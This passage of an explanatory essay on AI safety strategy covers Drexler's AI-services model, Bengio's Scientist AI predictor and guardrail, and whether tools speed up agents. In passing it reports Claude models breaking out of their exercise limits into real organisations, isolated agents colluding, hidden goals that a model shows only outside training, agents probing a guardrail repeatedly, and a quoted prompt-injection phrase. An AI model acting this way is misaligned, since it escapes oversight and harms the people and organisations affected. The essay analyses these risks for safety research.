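Dividing AI into services does nothing to prevent misuse, such as someone searching for toxic molecules. Drexler accepts this, and worries more about people using the services for harm than about what the services might do by themselves.

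### Whether one general system would do better

The main difficulty, according to AI researcher Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks also don't divide neatly. While writing the critique, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly revise it, and couldn't see how separate services would share that work. An experienced vaccine researcher might reject a candidate because it resembles one that failed ten years ago. A chain of services would catch the resemblance only if somebody had thought to pass along information about the earlier failure.

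Ngo also expected many services to need the same abilities, which would make it more efficient to merge them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who discussed the report with Drexler, predicted a gradual shift to integrated systems. Collections of services would come first because they need less data and computation, and integrated systems would then overtake them at one task after another. At any given time, collections would still do the hardest tasks that AI could do.

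Drexler answers that no single training objective covers organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots. An integrated system must also coordinate its skills, and he argues that separate services could be coordinated by the same methods while remaining easier to inspect. This is a good argument that a collection of services could match an integrated system, but it doesn't show that the collection would be cheaper to build.

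Other critics think agency itself makes systems more capable. Gwern Branwen argued that an agent can improve its own thinking, for instance by choosing what to learn. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) similarly notes that animals choose where to look and people choose which books to read, and suggests that AI systems that make such choices may eventually outperform those that don't. Chai and Railton go further and call agency a core element of how AI can become more intelligent, as it was in evolution, though they also consider it a distinctive source of risk.

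Drexler's model can accommodate some of this. One service can choose training data for another, and a developer can train a system by having it act, then release a fixed version for a narrow job. But some tasks, including much research, require a system to decide what to investigate next, and a service that does them will have considerable agency.

### When the collection acts as an agent

A collection of services needs something to coordinate it. In the vaccine example, the agency's staff do this. If they had approved the last 50 recommendations without changes, they might reasonably add a service that picks the candidates, orders the experiments and keeps the project file. That service would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow the project for a year or more, so it would be a long-running agent that uses the other services as tools.

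Ngo warned about such an overseer, and about companies that replace their chief executive with AI and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that the second case was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. But he expected people to keep making the most important decisions themselves, because strategic decisions usually leave time to think and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options. Ngo replied that an executive who can't improve on the AI's advice adds nothing.

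Shah suggested dividing the coordinator too. A planner would think for an hour and write a plan, and a separate system would carry out the next step. Both systems would be bounded, but an hour is long enough to write a plan that includes deceiving the regulator. The real advantage is that a person or a rival service could read the written plan before any of it was carried out, though an owner in a hurry could remove that check.

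Competition between services can also cause harm even when none of them misbehaves. Suppose five firms sell design services to the agency, which renews contracts with the firms whose proposals officials approve most often. Proposals that mention fewer doubts win approval slightly more often. After several rounds, the doubts have largely disappeared from the proposals, though no firm told its system to hide them and no system planned to. Drexler compares this to competition for attention, which rewards news that spreads whether or not it is true.

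Selection could even produce something like self-preservation, because services that keep their users and attract more computing power will spread, whatever their components are trained to do. Drexler calls such tendencies tropisms, the word for a plant's growth towards light. A regulator who inspected each service separately would miss them, because they exist only in the market as a whole.

### Building an agent from the parts

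Drexler admits that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. He also says that advanced services would make general agents easier to build, and that somebody will probably build one unless others prevent it. He hopes that powerful services will come first, so that people can use them to detect and contain dangerous agents that come later. This ordering is a form of differential development.

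Alexander suspects there will be pressure to build general agents because a collection of services that only suggests plans to people would achieve less. Critics also asked why general agents should be delayed at all, since once a good planner exists, somebody could connect it to a system that carries out plans and give both access to the internet. Drexler had expected general agents to require new scientific breakthroughs. Without that delay, defenders would have little time to prepare.

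### How the model has fared

Drexler's report appeared shortly before large language models changed the field. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written about four years later, says the report gives the general impression that developers would train a separate model for each task. In practice, they train one general model at great expense and then adapt it cheaply. In the assessment's hypothetical example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, so ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies would automate the economy gradually, beginning with the most profitable work. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, ten tasks cost only $1.009 trillion, and companies would soon automate almost everything else.

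This counts against the part of the model that had general ability spread across many separately developed systems. It also concentrates development in the few firms that can afford a leading general model. That might make the industry easier to regulate, but it weakens one of Drexler's main safeguards, which is to have different services check one another. Suppose each of three critics misses 10% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only

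0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

of the flaws. If they are adapted from the same general model, and half of each critic's misses are flaws that all three overlook, they will jointly miss at least 5%.

Drexler reconsidered the report in 2023 and accepted much of this. He had imagined specialised systems, whereas one language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to develop than the report had suggested, and that people would probably build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable team, and he noted that a general model makes it easier to produce specialised ones. He was also reassured by how much language models learned from text without having to act, though this is less reassuring now that developers give models extensive practice at long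 tasks.

Drexler's newer proposals keep the division of work but allow the parts to share a general model. *The Open Agency Model* argues for systems in which some AIs propose plans, others advise on them, and others carry out the ones people choose. Drexler notes that people already use AI this way to plan travel, where the bounded task is making the reservations. *Role Architectures* applies the idea to language models, giving each a specific role with set inputs and a limited range of actions. Developers then only have to make the model behave acceptably in that role, rather than in every possible situation. By June 2025, *AI Prospects* was describing even the generalist as a specialised role.

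AI products in late 2026 partly fit this picture. Developers often run teams of models in which one divides up a job and others do the parts, and users mostly ask for bounded results such as a working program. However, each model may be a capable agent, and the same product can both write software and plan a marketing campaign. The structure comes from how people use the models, and a user can change it with a few sentences of instructions.

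Teams also need enforced limits on communication. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack were supposed to be isolated, but they coordinated anyway. Drexler argues that developers can readily prevent collusion among AIs that differ from one another, compete, and keep no memory of past dealings. The incident doesn't refute this, because the agents could leave each other lasting messages, but it shows that a plan to keep services separate offers no protection unless the separation is enforced.

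### Proofs as a model service

The clearest recent success for bounded requests is in mathematics. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that month, a problem open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no method can compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

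Theorem proving in Lean is very close to Drexler's definition of a service. The request is a precise statement, the result is a file containing the proof, and checking the proof takes far less work than finding it. Nobody has to trust or understand the system that wrote the proof, because Lean checks the file the same way whoever wrote it. The system can be as general and opaque as its developers like, as long as it can affect the world only through the file.

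People must still confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, since Lean will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A checker also doesn't test anything outside the logic, such as whether earlier work is properly credited. In November a committee of outside experts accepted OpenAI's computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This settles half of a famous prize problem, and the other half was still open late that month. But the committee, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

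Being able to check a system's answer also doesn't limit how the system looks for it. The Claude models that broke into real organisations in 2026 were doing exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of text, an easily checked result. The boundary on their resources failed. That boundary is easy to enforce in mathematics, because a system can search for a proof on a computer with no network connection. A vaccine project needs laboratories, suppliers and patients, so its services can't be sealed off as completely.

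The checks are weaker in most other work. Tests of ordinary software catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for. A vaccine trial takes months and still misses rare harms. If a side effect occurs in 1 in 100,000 people, a trial that gives the vaccine to 30,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including even one case.

Supporters of tool AI could therefore fund better checks, such as precise software specifications and cheaper laboratory tests, as well as better models. Better checks would let people safely hand more kinds of work to a bounded service. But they would also help developers train agents, since reinforcement learning works best when a program can score the result.

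## Scientist AI and predictors trained to have no goals

Programs can check proofs, but not forecasts such as how many patients a new drug will harm over the next ten years, so people have to trust the system that answers questions like that. Yoshua Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, is to train a predictor, a model that only estimates how probable statements are, in a way that never gives it a reason to answer dishonestly. If this works, premise 3 becomes easier to believe, because people could get expert answers in every field from a system with no goals of its own.

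### From containing an oracle to training one

The idea builds on earlier work on oracles. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, considers how people might control and use them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe this tradition as an attempt to get disinterested answers by containing a fully formed superintelligence. But containment can't stop a system with goals from pursuing them through its answers. Bengio and colleagues would instead train the AI inside the box, using methods that should make it very unlikely to develop any preferences.

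Bengio and twelve co-authors had already presented Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which warned about the leading companies' focus on general agents. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit Bengio founded to build the system, divides agency into affordances (what a system is able to do), goal-directedness and intelligence in a non-technical overview. Developers would limit affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence. The result would be close to the passive oracles Aguirre allows.

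The 2026 paper supplies the mathematics. It relies on the difference between predicting what agents will do and being one. A detective can predict where a burglar will strike next without wanting to steal anything. Bengio blames the misbehaviour of current agents largely on training them to imitate people and rewarding them for pleasing people, and the design avoids both. The Predictor would have no agency. It would also have no persistence, because it would keep no memory from one question to the next. It would need a little self-modelling to forecast the effects of its own published answers.

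### From a web page to a released answer

In the first stage, software rewrites every source so that "X" becomes "someone claimed X", along with the author, place and date. For example, a Flat Earth Society page states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The software records only that the society stated this in 2025, which is true. Similarly, "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said hello. An ordinary language model would learn to continue a plea not to be switched off, but here the plea becomes evidence about the person who wrote it. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements enter the data as plain facts.

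Bengio and colleagues list what this rewriting must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. This is a substantial gap because the software would have to process an enormous body of text and recognise, for instance, when a sentence that looks like a measurement is really an advertisement. They would have it treat most sources as claims by default, and mislabelling a fact as a claim is safer than the reverse.

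In the second stage, developers train the Predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves once the evidence is taken into account:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Here y is the statement, x is the context of the question, Dₙ is the set of n rewritten records, and P₀ is the prior, which gives the probabilities before any evidence. Suppose many websites say that a herb prevents migraine, and the prior gives this a 10% chance. The websites would praise the herb with probability 0.9 if it worked and 0.6 if it didn't, because shops sell it either way. The posterior is then

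(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14,

so the praise makes little difference. If the data also include measurements from a clinical trial, with a result that has probability 0.8 if the herb works and 0.05 if it doesn't, the posterior rises to about 0.73. A model that imitated the websites would simply recommend the herb.

Most of the data would consist of claims, so the Predictor would rarely see the truth of a claim directly. The design therefore requires the possible causes of somebody writing "the herb works" to include the herb actually working. A second component, the Explainer, proposes this and other hidden causes. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system can average over several sets of causes to reach an answer. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose the outline of a proof. People can read these intermediate statements, which gives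 them more to check than a probability alone.

The third stage is a scaffold that decides whether to release the answer. People first define a harmful event H, and the Predictor estimates its probability if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The scaffold then compares the two on a logarithmic scale:

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)).

Q is the Predictor's estimate. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. For example, releasing an answer about a virus might raise the chance of an epidemic from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Δ is then about 1.1, so a scaffold with α = 0.5 would withhold the answer.

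A large increase in risk can look small on the log-odds scale. If an answer would raise the chance of an epidemic from 10% to 15%, Δ is only 0.46, so the same scaffold would release the answer although it adds far more risk. Small increases can also add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds by 0.05, every one passes, but together they multiply the odds of harm by about 148. Bengio and colleagues recognise this second problem and set a separate limit for the whole deployment, but they leave it to developers to show that the rule for single answers keeps the total below that limit. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is often false in a clinic. A doctor who gets no reply about a dangerous drug interaction may prescribe the drug.

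### Training that ignores consequences

The central requirement is consequence-invariance: no training signal may depend on what deployed predictions cause. This rules out reinforcement learning from user ratings, profits or patients' health. Developers also may not choose between saved versions of the Predictor by checking which one's forecasts came true after release, because a version could score well by publishing forecasts that made themselves true. They may still record what happened after release and include it as ordinary evidence when they train a new Predictor.

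The rule also forbids a company from releasing several versions and keeping the one its customers like best, because that selects for consequences even if the training code never refers to customers. Most software companies do this routinely. Anyone selling a Scientist AI would have to stop, or at least make sure that popularity never affected which Predictor they kept.

An example in the 2026 paper shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. A counter moves one step up or down each turn, and any published forecast from 25% to 75% for an upward step becomes the true probability of that step. A predictor could therefore drive the counter to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the counter was lower and 25% whenever it was higher. All its forecasts would be correct, so testing their accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

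The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses symmetry to exclude this. Nothing known in advance distinguishes up from down in the example, so swapping the two directions should swap the forecasts and change nothing else. A predictor that assigns a 75% probability to an upward step at +5 must assign the same probability to a downward step at −5. The predictor that steers towards +10 forecasts an upward step in both places, so it breaks the rule. The ideal posterior always satisfies the rule, but a partly trained Predictor may not, so Bengio and colleagues apply the rule to the training process, which must treat mirror-image Predictors alike.

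This protection has limits, as the paper acknowledges. A predictor that steered the counter towards zero would pass, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyse. Coin flips have plenty, but a government's decision to fund or close an AI developer has no obvious mirror image. The simpler requirement, that no outcome feeds back into training, is likely to provide more of the protection in practice. An auditor with access to the training code could check much of that requirement.

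Self-fulfilling predictions still leave the scaffold with a choice. Suppose a doctor continues treatment only if the forecast chance of survival is above 50%, and the patient has an 80% chance with treatment and a 10% chance without it. Forecasts of 80% and 10% would both prove accurate. In general, the scaffold looks for a value q that the Predictor would still give after taking into account the effect of publishing it:

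q = Q(y | x, publish q).

When several values qualify, the scaffold chooses between them by written criteria that people can audit, such as which one leads to less predicted harm. Here it would publish 80%. When none qualifies, as when a warning about traffic empties the road, it can publish the value that comes closest. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's worry about medical advice, because it moves the choice between outcomes out of the network and into readable code that follows criteria people set.

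### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, after the guardrail has filtered them, raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit over the whole deployment, compared with answering nothing. Their main theorem says that at every step of training,

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

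R_shell and C_bad are defined by sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the honest posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when their parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

As an illustration, take an R_shell of one in a million and a C_bad of 100. The probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most

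100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001,

or one in ten thousand. The proof is short. If the dangerous share is at most one in ten thousand in every band, it is at most one in ten thousand overall, whichever band training ends in. With a C_bad of a million, though, the bound would be 1, which says nothing. Nobody has measured either quantity, and the paper says that neither can be computed directly in practice. The safety case therefore rests on arguments that both are small.

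The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually make 100 healthy users ill. To allow this, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any one of these mistakes and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be

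0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence seems doubtful here, because a Predictor that generally underestimated the harm of flattery would misjudge most of the 10,000 messages for the same reason. If one Predictor in 1,000 did this, R_shell would be at least about 0.001 for this harm.

An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with very many dimensions, only a few of which matter for a particular harm. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, 100 of them matter, and harm occurs if those 100 contain 5% of the total squared error, when 1% would be typical. If every error direction is equally likely, fewer than one Predictor in 10⁸⁹ is dangerous. The appendix notes that dangerous Predictors may not be this rare if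 harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises, as errors from a shared blind spot might.

For C_bad, the argument is that nothing in training aims at producing dangerous Predictors, so training would favour them only if some feature it responds to happened to go with danger. This argument is plausible for many features but less reassuring for competence, because a network that learns to predict human schemers very well may develop machinery that could also be used for scheming. The comparison also requires untrained networks that predict as well as trained ones, and random networks almost never do, so nobody could collect a sample.

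The claims are at least falsifiable. Researchers could train many Predictors, search each narrow band for dangerous ones, and reject a proposed value of R_shell if they found too many. Finding none wouldn't prove the value was right.

People who doubt the argument about C_bad can rely on a simpler result that doesn't use C_bad or R_shell. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the honest posterior, and the system is then safe if the posterior behind the guardrail is safe. This result doesn't protect against a dangerous Predictor that appears in training before the Predictor gets close to the honest posterior.

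### Hidden goals and unspoken knowledge

A network might develop goals without being rewarded for them. It could then answer accurately almost everywhere and underestimate harm only where that served its goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would either reveal its scheme in the Explainer's statements or have to depart from the honest posterior on many safety questions. Those departures would raise its training loss and require a kind of coordination that Bengio and colleagues expect to be rare. The network's lack of memory makes this coordination even harder.

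The increase in loss would depend on how often training includes questions about harm, so the design reserves a minimum share of training for them. If that share is 1% and a Predictor gives false answers to one in 1,000 of these questions, only one training question in 100,000 gets a false answer. Ordinary errors could easily hide the resulting increase in loss. The reply then depends mainly on such Predictors being rare, which is what R_shell is supposed to measure.

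An experiment by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero makes the worry somewhat more concrete. They disturbed the activations of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters by switching some off or adding random noise. The models could detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two kinds apart. Developers sometimes switch off activations during training and add noise during use, so a model might be able to tell whether it is being trained. A network with a hidden goal could use that information to behave well only during training, though the experiment doesn't show that any model has such a goal.

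A related objection is that a model may hold information that it doesn't report, which researchers call the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues partly address it by using the same language for observed facts and hidden causes, so that people can ask about a hidden cause directly. Each statement from the Explainer also gets a probability that affects the answer, and a false but plausible explanation should conflict with the Predictor's other estimates. Bengio and colleagues concede that this doesn't work for information the model can't put into words. Research on introspection has found models that hold information about their own state without reporting it.

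The most important uncertainty is whether a Predictor judging the statement "the herb works" will learn to estimate whether the herb works or whether a reputable source would say so. The two estimates agree on most questions but differ when reputable sources are wrong, which is where an honest predictor would be most valuable. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour real facts because one fact can explain many records. For example, the fact that a compound is poisonous can explain laboratory results, hospital reports and warnings in several languages. They present this as an assumption for experiments to test, and suggest comparing a model's answers to "X is true" and "someone claimed X", and to paraphrases and translations of the same question. The most informative test cases would be claims that most sources repeat but that unpublished measurements refute.

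### What the guarantee excludes

The theorem covers only danger that comes from the Predictor's own hidden tendencies. It doesn't cover misuse, or mistakes that result from too little data or computation. A poisoner could use a perfectly honest Predictor to find the most toxic molecule, with only the guardrail to prevent it. The posterior itself may also underestimate the danger of, for instance, a new kind of virus that no record describes, and a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would make the same mistake.

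The theorem doesn't cover the safety of agents that developers build on top of a Predictor, or the behaviour of several interacting Predictors. It also doesn't cover attacks that use questions designed to trick the system or training data chosen to mislead it. The rewriting stage might help with some of these attacks. An instruction hidden in a web page would become "this page says to ignore previous instructions", which describes the page and gives the Predictor no command to follow. But an attacker might target the rewriting software instead.

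People must also define H. Bengio and colleagues admit that defining harm well enough to withstand a system optimising against the definition would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't think the definition has to be that good, because only the guardrail uses it and the Predictor has no incentive to exploit its gaps. This is an advantage over training an agent to avoid harm, but the advantage is smaller when an outside agent submits its plans to the guardrail, because that agent may have an incentive to exploit the gaps.

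With these exclusions, the system could still forecast, judge evidence and score hypotheses, which covers much of what people want from AI in research, but it wouldn't run experiments or treat patients by itself. Critics expect that competitive AI will have to gather information and adapt as it goes. Bengio and colleagues answer that a scaffold or a person can do this, provided that what the Predictor learns from a search or a simulation only improves its current answer and never rewards it for affecting the world. It is a separate question whether people would accept that arrangement or turn the Predictor into an agent.

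### Funding and evidence so far

LawZero started in June 2025 with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by August, when it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. By July 2026 it had about 40 employees and hoped to have around 100 within a year, according to Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Also in July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026).

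In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. In September, the two countries announced up to C$300 million for it, according to LawZero (2026), several times what LawZero had raised from donors in its first few months. This shows that governments will fund a safer kind of AI without first agreeing to restrain humanlike AI.

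There is much less evidence that the design works. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and the work on disturbed activations tested ordinary language models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first is meant to be a guardrail that estimates whether an action by a model such as Claude or Gemini would cause harm, and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

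A guardrail is a sensible first product because it can be useful before a predictor is good enough to replace other AI systems. But it may not have the properties that the paper argues for. The paper says developers should not start the Predictor from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people. Patriquin quotes a LawZero vice-president who imagines building the group's methods into other companies' models. Bengio and colleagues say that retraining an existing model with their methods could help show whether the approach improves safety and reasoning. But their argument would not fully apply to the retrained model.

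A guardrail also has to stop agents that can try repeatedly. Suppose it misses one harmful plan in 10,000. An agent that submitted 10,000 different harmful plans would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and an agent that learned what the guardrail tends to miss would have a better chance. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one of several layers of protection. When an agent proposes a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the patch's likely benefits and harms, and partly independent checks would supplement its estimate. Operators could also limit how many plans an agent may submit and call in a person after the first few refusals.

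## Whether progress in tools also speeds up agents

The paper on Scientist AI concedes that developers could build an agent around its Predictor. They could also build agents around other tools. Premise 4 is that advancing tools does not also speed up agents. If it is false, the policy is no longer differential, because money for tools also funds the technology that the policy is meant to slow.

The premise can be partly true. Suppose funding makes useful tools arrive t years earlier, and agents arrive c years earlier for every year that tools gain. The time society has with tools before agents arrive then grows by

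t × (1 − c).

Here c is the number of years sooner that agents arrive for each year sooner that tools arrive. If tools arrive three years earlier and c is 0.3, society gains about two years of using tools to prepare, although agents arrive almost a year sooner. If c is 1, society gains no extra time with tools and has three years less to prepare. Nobody has measured c, and it surely differs between kinds of tool.

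### Bostrom's example of coupled technologies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls two technologies coupled if developing one strongly tends to lead to the other. The first may be a necessary step towards the second, or the second may be such an obvious application of the first that somebody will build it. His example is whole brain emulation, the simulation of a particular person's brain. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to that part of the book, lists reasons to want emulations before other advanced AI. People may understand the performance of emulations better, emulations would inherit human values, and the transition might be slower.

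An emulation project would have to learn a lot about how the brain processes information before it could copy a whole person. Other researchers could use that partial knowledge to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing anyone's mind. Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI would probably come before emulation, as he wrote in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* in The Conversation. He also considered it less safe than either emulations or AI designed from scratch.

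Some invented numbers show why this matters. Say the chance of catastrophe is 10% if emulations come first, 20% with AI designed from scratch and 30% with neuromorphic AI. If a push for emulation has only a 40% chance of producing emulations first, and otherwise produces neuromorphic AI, the risk is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%,

which is slightly worse than making no push at all. A funder therefore has to consider what an attempt to build the safer technology will probably produce, as well as how safe that technology would be.

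With language models the coupling is more direct, because a finished tool can itself become the main component of an agent.

### How a model that answers becomes one that acts

Suppose a user asks a chat model why a booking program rejects 29 February. The model suggests a correction, but the user has to find the right file, change it and test the result. To make the model do all this, a developer adds a loop, tools, memory and usually some training.

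A scaffold supplies the loop. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, writes each round as

aₜ ~ π(a | hₜ₋₁, q), oₜ ~ Obs(aₜ, R).

Here q is the user's request, R is the code being repaired, and hₜ₋₁ is the record of everything that has happened so far. The model π picks an action aₜ, such as opening a file, and the computer returns an observation oₜ, such as the file's contents. The scaffold adds both to the record and calls the model again.

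An agent's tools can be very simple. The agent in *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) can view files, edit them, run commands and submit the finished work. The growing record of the agent's work serves as its memory for a single job.

Training matters because a model can't use tools unless it reliably produces correctly formatted requests. Developers can train the model to imitate trajectories, which are records of an agent's complete runs, or use reinforcement learning. Dettmers (2026), one of Shen's co-authors, describes raising an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0% to 24% on SWE-bench, a standard test of coding agents.

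### What the conversion costs

SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from public Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes make the failing tests pass without breaking any others. Most studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people have checked.

Shen and colleagues found a cheap way to produce trajectories. A teacher model that is already a capable agent starts from a random function in some code and makes a change. It then describes the change and tries to reproduce it from that description alone. The team expected to keep only runs in which the two versions largely matched, but runs with no matching lines were equally good training data. In their view, the student model can learn even from a wrong solution how to find its way around the code and turn an intention into an edit. At this scale, the training seems to teach a way of working more than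 programming itself.

Other studies started from models of different sizes. Olmedo (2025), in *mini-coder*, trained a very small model on 400,000 trajectories. *SWE-Universe* (2026) used mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final adjustments, to improve an already fairly good model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, applied reinforcement learning to a 9-billion-parameter model.

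| Starting model | Added training | Reported cost | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Imitation of 400,000 runs (Olmedo) | Not given | 4.0% | 26.8% |
| Qwen 3-32B | Imitation of 400 runs (Shen and colleagues) | $75 | 24.4% | 33.5% |
| Qwen 3-32B | Imitation of 16,000 runs (Shen and colleagues) | $2,987 | 24.4% | 46.6% |
| Qwen 3-32B | Reinforcement learning, SkyRL-Agent | $9,202 | 24.4% | 39.4% |
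| Qwen 3-32B | Reinforcement learning, DeepSWE | $18,360 | 24.4% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-Next | Mid-training (*SWE-Universe*) | Not given | 50.3% | Over 61% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Reinforcement learning (Zhang and colleagues) | Not given | 57.2% | 62.6% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different scaffolds and memory limits, and Zhang and colleagues left out about a fifth of the problems. The figures for SkyRL-Agent and DeepSWE come from Shen and colleagues, who say their own agents outperformed earlier fully open ones for about $2,000 and 40 GPU-days, or about 30 hours on the 32 GPUs they started with.

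Training the underlying model costs vastly more. A common estimate is that training takes 6 × N × D FLOP, or arithmetic operations, for a model with N parameters and D tokens of text. If a model with 32 billion parameters learns from 30 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a recent open model, this comes to

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 4 million hours. At the $2 an hour that Shen and colleagues assume, that would cost about $8 million, or 4,000 times the $2,000 it took to make the model a competent coding agent.

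This ratio leaves out the cost of the teacher. Developers without a teacher to copy have used reinforcement learning, which cost several times as much in the table. The practice tasks also cost money to build, and *daVinci-Env* (2026) puts the total for one large collection at over $1.47 million. But these are largely one-time costs, because once a developer has published a good agent or a set of tasks, everyone else can convert their own models cheaply.

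Progress in tools may do less to speed up agents that work for long periods, which are the ones the policy mainly aims to slow. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia prepares its Nemotron models, whose pretraining data contain almost no examples of agents at work. Nvidia gave the larger of two models 280 billion tokens of mid-training, mostly natural software data with a small share of agent trajectories, and then fine-tuned it. The model scored 74.3% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72.9% after fine-tuning alone. On a benchmark of longer and harder tasks, the extra stage raised the score from 11.7% to only 15.7%. However, the strongest commercial agents have since become much better at such work.

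Developers of open models increasingly do the conversion to agents themselves. Zhang and colleagues started from a model that solved 57.2% of the problems before they trained it, and it has less than a third as many parameters as the one Shen and colleagues used. A model that someone downloads to answer questions may therefore already be a competent agent that only needs a scaffold.

### Whether agents should come later or sooner

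The most obvious conclusion is that better tools speed up the development of agents. Using the same teacher and method, Shen and colleagues got a score of 31.7% from an 8-billion-parameter model and 46.6% from a 32-billion-parameter one. A laboratory that improves a general chat model therefore advances agents too, whether or not it intends to build any. Supporters of this view would slow work on general models as well as agents, or support only tools that are hard to convert into agents.

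The planning-overhang argument is that society should instead speed up agents and slow the tools that plan, so that people meet weak agents first. If powerful planning tools already exist, the first agent with a lasting aim of its own can consult them. Society would then lose the period people once expected, in which early agents would plan poorly, do limited damage and improve gradually, giving society time to learn. Suppose a ban holds agents at their present level while tools improve for five years. When the ban ends, or somebody breaks it, a small team could convert the latest tool into an agent within days, and agents would make up most of the five years almost at once.

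Even safety research can add to the overhang. If research on how models work internally raises a tool's planning to human level, people gain little because they can already plan that well, while an agent that was worse at planning gains a lot. The exception is research that also lets people inspect or control the agents.

The argument is right that holding back only agents deprives people of practice with weaker ones. Anthropic's incidents in 2026 led it to test training that made its models less reckless, and the company could not have learned as much from a chat model. A ban makes the eventual agents arrive more suddenly and leaves people less experienced, but it doesn't make those agents more capable than they would otherwise have been at that date. Nvidia's results also suggest that the jump would be smaller for long tasks, which need more than a quick conversion.

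The risk of an overhang is a weak argument for speeding up agents, because slowing the planning tools would also prevent an overhang, without bringing the dangers of agents forward. A government could also let researchers study new agents in sealed environments while banning their commercial use. The risk is a good argument against improving general planners as fast as possible during a ban on agents.

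### Barak's intelligence forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak draws a different conclusion from the small size of the final training stage. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he estimates that the developers of GPT-3.5 used 99.9% of their computation to train a model to predict text, and the rest to turn it into a useful chatbot. He compares the predictor to a forklift that a person or an AI agent can drive. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion strongwoman who carries 300 kg, and Barak thinks intelligence, like strength, can belong to the combination of driver and machine.

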